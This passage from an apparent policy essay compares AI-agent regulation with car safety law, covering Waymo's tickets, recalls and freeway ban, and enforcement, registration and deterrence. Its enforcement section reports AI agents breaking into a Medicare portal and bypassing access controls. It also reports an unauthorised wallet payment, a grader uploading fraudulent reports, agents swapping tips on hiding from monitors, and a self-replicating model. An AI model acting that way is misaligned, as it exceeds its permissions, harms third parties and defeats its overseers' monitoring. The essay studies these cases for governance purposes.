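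The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in 1975, arguing that a driver who feels safer may drive faster or less attentively. Suppose that belts and padding cut an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but drivers become less careful and have 25% more crashes. The number of deaths inside cars stays the same, because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. Belts and padding don't protect pedestrians, so if crashes involving them also rise by 25%, 25% more of them die.

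Peltzman built a statistical model of death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, and used it to project death rates to 1972. Actual death rates were no lower than projected, and Peltzman concluded that the standards had not reduced the overall death rate. Fewer occupants died per accident, but there were more accidents and more pedestrian deaths.

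Critics replied that the result depended heavily on how the model extended earlier trends, and that the totals included vehicles the new standards did not cover. In 1981, Leon Robertson avoided some of these problems by comparing cars built before and after the standards while both were on the same roads. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. In a 2003 paper on state laws requiring seat belt use, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belt use reduced deaths among occupants. They found no significant increase among pedestrians and cyclists, where Peltzman's effect should have appeared.

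The strong version of Peltzman's argument, that drivers cancel the entire benefit of safety devices by driving less carefully, now looks wrong. It is plausible that they cancel part of the benefit of some devices, and the same could happen with AI if users check an agent's work less carefully because they know its developer has passed an audit.

Between 1979 and 2002, annual road deaths fell by about 16% in the United States but by roughly half in Britain, Canada and Australia. In 2004 Leonard Evans, who had spent a career in research at General Motors, blamed the difference on an American preoccupation with vehicles at the expense of driver behaviour. The comparison does not isolate the effect of conduct rules, because traffic grew at different rates in these countries and all of them had their own vehicle standards. But American cars were not obviously worse, so it is hard to explain the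 gap by vehicle design alone.

Seat belts account for more than half of Kahane's total, and they needed both a standard for manufacturers and a rule for the people in the car. Federal standards put belts in every new car from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to buckle up. Other states followed, and by 2012 about 86% of people wore belts. The federal standard had achieved little of its potential for fifteen years because no law required people to use the belts, though such a law would have been useless if cars didn't have them.

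### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 1966 Act regulated vehicles but did not require a federal license to start a car company. It also had no rules on whether a company was well run, guarded its designs or listened to its safety engineers. Its main requirements applied once a manufacturer put a vehicle on the market. It did not limit how dangerous an experimental car could be on a private test track, because the car was unlikely to hurt anyone outside the track.

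The Act is therefore a better precedent for standards on AI models than for entity-based regulation. It offers no real parallel to the risks that most worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, such as the theft of a powerful algorithm or the dangerous use of a model inside the company that built it. The authorisation of British banks is a better precedent for licensing frontier developers.

The separation also relied on a human driver. A council could license drivers, an examiner could test them, and a court could fine or disqualify them without restricting the car, which someone else could still drive. After a crash, investigators could ask separately whether the driver was drunk and whether the brakes had failed, and different people could be responsible for each.

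An AI agent has no driver separate from the product. The model its developer built decides what to do at the timber supplier's login page, just as a driverless car's software decides what to do at a red light. To correct how such a system behaves, somebody has to change the product, and an update to the model changes every copy that receives it.

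## Driverless cars: both kinds of rule applied to one machine

Until July 2026, a California police officer who saw a driverless car run a red light had nobody to ticket, because tickets for moving violations, such as speeding or an illegal turn, go to the driver. Parking tickets attach to the car, so the registered owner has to pay no matter who parked it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that driverless taxis were immune from tickets for moving violations, which left parking fines as perhaps one of the only ways to penalise them.

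In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn. The officers found nobody in the driver's seat, contacted the company and let the car go without a ticket.

Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 made the owner identify the driver, but that would not have helped here because there was no driver. California told the police to take their complaint to the manufacturer, though it could have made the owner pay for moving violations, as it does for parking violations.

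### From the officer's notice to the permit

Since 1 July 2026, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a self-driving car can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company that makes the technology. If the officer has stopped the car, they can tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming and leave it with the registration and insurance papers, or hand it to a company representative at the scene. Without a stop, the officer sends the notice to an address the company has given in advance.

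The company then has 72 hours after receiving the notice to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). An officer who reasonably believes that the car's driving put other people at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The DMV's memo sets no fine for a notice. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fixed penalty, and the matter usually ends there. The company pays nothing, but the notice gives the DMV more information about its software, and the DMV can revoke its permit to operate. The DMV depends on the accused company to forward the notice, but hiding one would be risky because the police know they issued it and the company could lose its permit.

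The permit is the kind of licence that some people want for frontier developers. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must test it for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. The law firm Covington explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will assess its substance, possibly with outside experts. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, but the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk".

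The test miles cannot settle that question. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so an average human driver would have about a 99.9% chance of covering 100,000 miles without one. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Nobody could require that many miles before a launch. The DMV can catch a bad system with the mileage rule, but it has to learn most of what it wants to know after the cars are carrying passengers.

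The DMV can therefore act later by demanding information about a violation or risky behaviour, or by limiting a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Even before these rules, its permit decisions could do a company serious damage. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The DMV also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

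Some of California's new conduct rules have no equivalent for human drivers. Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic message that marks an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A fire chief couldn't send such an order to every human driver near a fire. A company must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, which partly makes up for the lack of a driver they can speak to in person.

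The regulations may not survive unchanged. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, have vowed legal action, and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. Some design requirements, such as a light showing that the car is driving itself, may also conflict with federal power over vehicle standards.

### Waymo's parking tickets

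Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now been subject to nearly all of these tools. Parking tickets make up the longest part of its record. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports, from San Francisco's data, 4,178 tickets in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to mid-July. The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

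The fines did not obviously improve how the cars parked. Waymo's cars got about 80 tickets a week in 2025 and about 145 a week in 2026. They may not have been parking any worse, because the fleet in the wider Bay Area grew from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. The 2026 tickets cost only about $14 a week per car, which a taxi can earn back in a single trip.

Waymo says it is learning from its cars' mistakes, but *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that 577 of the tickets came from one address near Fisherman's Wharf. A human taxi driver who kept getting tickets there would probably stop elsewhere, and Waymo could make its whole fleet do the same by changing a map. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in that city, where 64 of the company's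 83 parking citations were for stopping in tow-away zones.

The company may have decided that the stops are worth the fines. It told The Washington Times that its cars usually pull into a restricted zone when the alternative is a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Herger, who accuses San Francisco of harassing driverless taxis, argues that legal stopping places are so scarce that a taxi can hardly avoid breaking the rules. The complaint about stopping places is fair, but buses lost more than two hours of service in 2024 because Waymo's cars had parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles, and a $115 fine gives the company little reason to take that delay into account.

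### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began to offer the public rides on freeways in November 2025. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo describes what went wrong the following spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

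Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, the company sent every driverless-capable car new software to help it recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported in late July that its cars were coming back.

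Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, but three cars entered a closed section on 9 November. A Waymo car also tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco on 10 November, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the construction incident to 5 November and the Highway Patrol incident to 6 November, but the recall filing supports 9 November for the construction incident.

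The DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the entries had continued despite restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents. Nobody had been hurt. The ban covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

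On 19 November Waymo filed two federal recalls, each apparently covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the repair. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had obeyed an officer's signals and then collided after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

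### Which measures changed how the cars drove

| Measure | How soon driving changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco parking fines, 2025–26 | No clear change in 18 months | Weekly tickets rose as the fleet grew |
| Waymo's own freeway restriction, May | One day after seven cars entered construction lanes | Waymo decided when to resume |
| Federal recall, June | New software in every driverless car within six weeks of those incidents | At least 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and November |
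| State freeway ban, November | Two days after the last reported construction-zone incident | The DMV decides when driverless cars may resume |

Taking the cars off the freeway worked fastest, whether the company or the state did it. The main difference was who decided when they could return. In June, Waymo itself judged that its repair was good enough. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that this time the company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Although a ban does not itself improve the software's ability to recognise cones, it gives the company a strong reason to do so, because Waymo loses business every week without freeway rides.

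Ordinary recalls fail when owners never bring their cars in, but Waymo owns all its driverless cars and can update them remotely. For this recall, it installed the June software in less than two weeks and did not have to write to any customers. But a software fix is harder to check than a mechanical one. A mechanic who replaces a cracked wheel can see that the crack has gone, while software that handles last month's construction zone may fail at the next one because the cones stand in a different pattern.

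The same weakness appears with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated the software by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, since most of the violations the agency knew about had happened after the update.

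The notices of noncompliance are harder to judge. They had been available for only four months when the DMV imposed the freeway ban, and it cited the incidents themselves as its reasons. A notice might have helped bring an incident to the DMV's attention, but a viral video could do that too. The incident counts also don't show whether the June software made errors rarer, because that depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

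### Fewer crashes, but repeated violations

A fleet can break traffic rules repeatedly and still injure fewer people than human drivers would. The most detailed evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people comes from the company's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares them with human crash rates in the same areas, calculated from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. The human rates are adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars spent most of their time, and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

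Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Rivers notes that by September 2026 Waymo put its reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

The design is reasonable, and companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, so Waymo's staff could not simply leave out the bad ones. The main uncertainty is in the data on human drivers, because police reports are incomplete and nobody records exactly where people drive. These problems could shift the estimate but are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

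The study provides little evidence about closed freeway lanes, though, because its human benchmark excluded freeways and its data ended before Waymo offered the public freeway rides. Crash counts also omit cars that speed past a road crew without hitting anyone. If such near misses are common, a car will eventually kill somebody, and several cars running the same software may make the mistake on the same night, as seven did on 18 May.

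California's response seems sensible. It banned the cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly endangered workers, and let them continue on ordinary streets, where the evidence of their safety is strong. Stopping the whole service would have pushed many passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. The freeway ban does the same kind of harm on a smaller scale, though nobody can yet estimate it well.

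### Britain's authorised companies

British law deals more thoroughly with the absence of a driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must set safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. That company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

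Under the Act, the person in a car that sometimes needs a human to take over is the "user-in-charge". They do not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. They must still be fit to drive and have insurance, and they become responsible for the driving again once the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so. A car that never needs a human to take over, like a driverless taxi, must have a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

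If an authorised car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the Act treats it as a traffic infraction. The regulator can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It can be a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information. Britain can fine a company for a moving violation, whereas California's notices impose no fine. But judging by San Francisco's parking tickets, the power to make a company correct its software probably matters more than the fine.

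The Act uses a conduct rule to decide what counts as bad driving and developer regulation to decide who is responsible for it. Parliament did not have to write a new traffic code for software, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a computer intended to speed. It is still uncertain how well this works, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

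In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court's reasoning pointed to the user. The British approach would reverse that reasoning for AI agents. If a similar law applied to purchasing agents, the furniture maker would not be blamed for a break-in it never requested, and the company authorised to answer for the agent would have to explain why the agent had guessed a password. That is fairer to the furniture maker and puts pressure on a company that can change the software. The protection would need limits, since a user who told the agent to break in should not escape blame.

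### What carries over to general-purpose AI

California could act within days partly because driving happens in public. Road crews, police officers and other motorists all saw Waymo's cars, and some could record them on their phones. When an agent enters a timber supplier's database, the only record may be an access log that nobody reads. Every car also has a number plate, but the supplier may not be able to tell whose agent visited, or whether the visitor was an agent at all.

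The rules of the road are also mostly settled. A row of cones across a lane means the lane is closed, and no court has to decide whether a driverless car may drive between them. No rule that clear yet governs which websites a shopping agent may enter. General-purpose agents also do far more kinds of work than a taxi, so Stoica's doubts about relying on tests before release apply more strongly to them.

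Ownership also matters. Waymo built the software, owns the cars and can change all of them within days, so it is the developer, the deployer and, in some respects, the user. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers is in a similar position, at least for the model itself. It could update all its agents at once to stop them from typing passwords into unfamiliar sites. A developer that has published its model for anyone to copy can't update the copies that other people run.

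Other parts of California's approach should transfer more easily. A regulator can restrict only the activity that has gone wrong, as the DMV did with freeways. For a purchasing agent, that might mean barring it from logging in to suppliers' sites while letting it compare published prices. The regulator can also require evidence that a repair works before the activity resumes, which seems especially important after Waymo's closed-lane and school-bus updates. And it can treat many copies of the same software as one driver, because eleven incidents in a fleet of 4,488 that shares its software are a pattern, while the same number among as many human drivers might be separate lapses.

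All this depends on the regulator having a permit it can restrict. The DMV took Waymo off the freeways before anyone had been hurt there. California's frontier AI law creates no permit for the state to restrict, and the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would apply only to an imminent catastrophe.

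## Enforcement: detecting a breach, tracing it and penalising it

To enforce a rule, somebody has to notice a breach, trace it to a person or firm, and impose a penalty that makes another breach less likely. Noticing and tracing were easy with Waymo's cars, but they are much harder with an AI agent that breaks into a computer system.

### How long a break-in can go unnoticed

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal AI agent at OpenAI broke into a government data portal while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics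 portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of the break-in from OpenAI. The company's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

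OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to record the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. A legal deadline could have shortened the wait after 12 August. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, the email would have been due by 15 August, if the law covered an incident this small. But a deadline would not have helped before OpenAI's staff knew what the agent had done.

Other cases came to light just as slowly. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its AI systems by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it on 26 June.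 OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

In both cases the agent had questioned in its working notes whether it should be doing this. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, but nobody had looked. The company says it has since extended its monitoring to all training by trial and error and all evaluations, and has cut models off from the live internet during both. Staff could not read billions of runs, so much of that monitoring has to be automatic. Automatic checks have failed too. OpenAI's grading software marked some of the answers from the hospital-data run as correct, and in the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, an AI model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

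These cases don't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because they include only those the company found and chose to publish. OpenAI announced its system for tracking and disclosing such cases in September. An industry analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) welcomed the system but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary". A rival that looked less hard for misbehaviour, or published nothing, would appear to have better-behaved agents.

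Outsiders sometimes find misconduct first. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The agents had used its pages for about two months to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The researchers could find the edits because the wiki was open to everyone. Its moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page.

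Breaches in ordinary use are easier to spot when somebody loses something. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). A customer who loses a place may well complain, but a timber supplier may never learn that an agent has copied its prices, because it still has them.

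Enforcing a conduct rule against theft of information depends heavily on the firm that runs the agent, which may have the only record of what happened and may also have to pay the fine.

### Few developers, but hard to see into

Officials have far fewer places to look for breaches when the duties fall on developers. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, one official could check in an afternoon whether each had published a safety framework. Checking whether the firms follow their frameworks is much harder, because the evidence is on their own computers.

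European authorities have strong powers to gather evidence of a breach. They can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, read source code, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The authorities can also act on reports from whistleblowers, complaints from companies that build on a model, and alerts from a scientific panel. The European Commission's AI Office has similar powers over the providers of the most capable models, but it needs the help of national authorities if a company refuses to let it onto the premises.

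But the AI Office has few people to use these powers. In late 2025 it reportedly had 125 staff, against a target of 140, spread across six units, including one for robotics and one called "AI for Societal Good". The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, an independent organisation that tests whether advanced AI agents are dangerous, had 30 staff for that narrower job.

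Pay is part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, and the leading AI companies pay senior experts in their European offices $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares. No public body is likely to match the companies, but the EU could close the gap with Britain, where the lowest salary in the range is higher than the AI Office's highest. The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers for its tests, whereas it is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs.

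Slow hiring makes the staff shortage worse. The AI Office has to follow the Commission's employment rules and balance its recruits among the member states, while those states are trying to hire the same kind of people for their own regulators.

A government can reduce its need for experts by relying on outside reviewers, as the FRONTIER Act would, but what they can find depends on how much the company shows them. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but outsiders can't do this with a model that a company keeps to itself. An outside tester could send a chatbot thousands of messages to see whether it ever encouraged self-harm, but could not tell how often real users send such messages, or whether the safe answers came from the model's training or from a filter added afterwards.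 The developer might also change the model after the test.

METR had also seen examples withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This counts against laws that rely on the public to read what companies publish, and in favour of giving someone outside the company access to unpublished material. METR got that access without being a regulator, but as a private organisation it cannot force a company to show it anything or to act on what it finds.

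### What an identifier, a log or a register would prove

If the timber supplier does discover that somebody has copied its favoured customers' prices, its access log will show the time, a network address and the account whose password the visitor used. The log will not show whether the visitor was a person or an AI agent, or who was responsible for the agent. A name chosen by the agent would not prove either. About half the accounts that edited DseWiki had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name.

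*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) surveys several proposals for closing this gap and promotes a registry design of its own. The simplest proposal is to require agents to present an identifier, which would show that an agent took part in a transaction. Activity logs would show what the agent did, and registration would link it to a person or company responsible for it.

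Hadfield explains the value of registering agents by comparing them with companies. Someone who wants to sue a company can look up the name and address for legal papers instead of tracking down its shareholders. A register of agents would do the same for someone with a claim against an agent's user or developer. Hadfield leaves legislators to decide which of them should be liable, or whether agents should eventually be able to own property and be sued themselves.

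Some versions record much more than a name. Kevin Werbach's scheme, which Blycha and colleagues describe, has three levels. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. The next level records its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how much autonomy it has. At the top level, the deployer also posts a bond to cover claims. Avishka Wickramaratna proposes recording spending limits, permitted types of asset and an expiry date. If the furniture maker's agent had permission to spend $5,000 on oak and spent $50,000, the record would show that it had exceeded its authority.

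| Record | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | An AI agent took part | Who is responsible, unless a register links the identifier to someone |
| Activity log | What the agent did and when | Whether the log is complete, if the firm under suspicion keeps it |
| Agent registration | Who must answer for the agent, and perhaps what it had permission to do | What it actually did |
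| Model registration | Who built the model and which tests the developer reported | Which customer's agent caused the harm |
| EU database of high-risk systems | That a system exists and who provides it | How it behaves in use, and anything about agents outside the high-risk list |

Even complete records may not show why something went wrong. Under the EU AI Act, providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their model or system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is difficult to establish when the system is an agent, because the model, a tool and the setting may together cause the harm, and a different firm may hold the data on each. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate the incident, but the act does not specifically require the provider to report its findings.

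Registration could also serve as the permit that California lacks for frontier models. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register for the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Companies that bought access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work, and could be penalised if they did not. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and law-abiding customers would stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that software might check the register each time a customer uses the model.

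The same check would work for agents. An agent that had broken the law could lose its registration, and it would then be unable to do business with anyone who checked its registration. Customers and trading partners would do most of the checking, so the regulator would need fewer staff.

This works on agents that want to trade, but an agent that breaks in does not need anyone to accept its registration. The agent at the timber supplier's login page had a working password, so the site would have treated it as an ordinary customer. The Medicare portal had no buyer or seller to make the check either. The agent there was also internal, whereas the 2023 proposal covers models that a developer wants to deploy in the country. An agent can also avoid the rule by posing as a person, unless the site asks people to prove who they are too, which would be a heavy burden on ordinary customers.

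Blycha and colleagues accept that registration would reduce harm only in proportion to how many agents were registered. Each business that turned away unregistered agents would make them less useful, but their operators could keep dealing with businesses that didn't require registration. An agent registered late would also have no record of who had authorised its earlier acts.

The hardest case is an agent that copies itself onto other people's machines. Blycha and colleagues cite a test at Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a small network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in step trivial, so the test does not show that the model could spread across well-defended computers. But if it did, the copies would have no owner to register them. Sellers of computing power might refuse them, but a register could not stop them from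 using machines they had already taken over.

### What the penalty has to exceed

A fine deters someone who weighs costs against benefits only if the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. In symbols, the condition is

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain. Suppose the break-in saves the furniture maker $2,000 on oak. There is a 20% chance that the supplier notices, a 25% chance that it can then trace the agent to the furniture maker, and a 20% chance that it can then prove its case. Multiplying these gives p = 1%, so the fine must exceed $200,000. If an identifier made tracing certain, p would rise to 4% and any fine above $50,000 would do.

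Better detection and tracing can therefore replace very large fines, which a small workshop might be unable to pay. They also make punishment fairer, because when p is 1%, one furniture maker in a hundred pays a ruinous fine for a breach that the other 99 got away with.

The calculation assumes that the furniture maker knew the agent might break in. If it did not know, the prospect of a fine could not have influenced its decision. After paying a fine, it could stop using the agent or block it from logging in to websites, but it could not retrain the model. The agent itself loses nothing when a fine is imposed, so the fine changes the agent's behaviour only if it leads somebody to change the software.

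Fines deter a developer only if it expects them to exceed the cost of prevention. Suppose its agents commit 1,000 such break-ins a year, and preventing them would cost $5 million a year in extra testing and lost sales. If each break-in carries a 1% chance of a $200,000 fine, the developer's expected fines are $2 million a year, so it saves money by letting the break-ins continue. If the chance rises to 4%, expected fines rise to $8 million and prevention becomes cheaper. San Francisco's parking tickets did little to change where Waymo's cars stopped, probably because they cost the company less than stopping elsewhere would have.

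Developers can also accidentally encourage misconduct when they train a model. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating. If the scoring program fails to detect that an agent cheated, it gives the agent credit for a good answer, which makes similar cheating more likely. Fining OpenAI would help if it led the company to improve its scoring, but fining a customer would not fix the problem.

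Penalties can encourage a firm to hide a breach that only it knows about. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the breach. California's frontier law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for concealing a reportable incident is at most $50,000. That is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though it would also have to consider its reputation and the risk of a whistleblower. If reporting would cost the company $2 million in fines and lost business, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million before reporting became cheaper. It therefore makes sense to treat firms that report promptly much more leniently than firms that conceal breaches.

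Australia's response to the Medicare breach partly follows this logic. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government quickly of cyber-security incidents, refuse independent checks of their models or breach other safety duties. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects of the breach had been minor but called it "completely unacceptable". He did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

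A government review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would therefore combine a rule about how AI systems behave with a rule about the firms that build them. Prosecutors would not have to show that anybody at the company wanted the model to break in, but they would still have to find out about the break-in and show what steps would have been reasonable. That last step is difficult when experts disagree about how to make agents safe. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, but those on criminal law commit it only to considering options.

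California is trying existing law instead. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including one in July on Hugging Face, an AI company. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. If the state wins, governments will need fewer new offences than Australia's review suggests.

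### Copied models, foreign developers and anonymous users

Both approaches are harder to enforce once a developer has published a model for anyone to copy. The developer has no logs from the copies to hand over and cannot switch them off. A conduct rule still applies to whoever runs a copy, but it can be enforced only if someone can find them. If the gain from a breach is large and the chance of being found is close to zero, no realistic fine satisfies the deterrence condition.

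Registration would expose some of these copies, because customers of a company selling a service built on a published model could check the register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads such a model for internal use should also have to check, and notes that open models were too small to count as frontier models under the proposed definition. The replication test suggests that their size is no longer a good reason to ignore them. Suspending a model's registration would stop honest businesses from using it, but not a criminal with a copy on a private server.

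The usual difficulty with foreign developers is punishing them, since their identity is known. The EU AI Act applies to providers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and to systems whose output is used in the EU. Authorities can order a provider to withdraw its product and, in some circumstances, ask other companies to block access to it. The duty on buyers in Hadfield's scheme would have a similar effect, since a foreign developer that refused to register would lose its commercial customers in the country.

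Both depend on the developer wanting those customers. A developer that sold nothing in Australia could still run an agent that broke into an Australian server, and the threat of losing the Australian market would not deter it. Australia could make the break-in a crime, but it would need another government's help to question the staff or seize the logs, and that government might want to protect its own company. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the Medicare breach, Australian officials might not have known which country to ask.

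Anonymous users are easier to trace and stop when they use a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can see their accounts, log what their agents do and cut them off. Requiring developers to keep those logs and give them to a court would make conduct rules much easier to enforce against users, but everyone else would lose some privacy. If someone opened an account with a stolen identity or payment card, the logs would lead investigators to the wrong person, though the developer could still close the account and stop the agent.

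## Liability: who pays when a system causes harm

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate the person an AI agent has harmed. That person usually has to sue under tort law, which decides when one party must pay for harm to another. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, such as those from the theft of the timber supplier's prices, so a physical injury is a simpler case to start with. Suppose the agent, once inside the supplier's system, turns up the heat in a drying kiln so that the oak will be ready sooner. The kiln catches fire and burns a worker, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to $400,000.

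### One fire and four legal routes

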